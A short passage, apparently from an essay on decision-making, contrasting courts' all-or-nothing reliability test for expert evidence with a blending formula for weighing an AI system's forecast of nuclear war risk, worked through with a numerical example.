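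Courts also make an all-or-nothing decision about reliability. The party offering expert evidence must show that the expert's method is more likely than not to be reliable. If the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the system's skill carries over to nuclear war, a court with the same view would exclude the forecast, leaving the official with 1%. The earlier blending formula instead gives 0.3 × 8% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.1%. The forecast should therefore change the official's decision if the reserve is worth building whenever the risk is above 2%, but not if it is worth building only above 5%.
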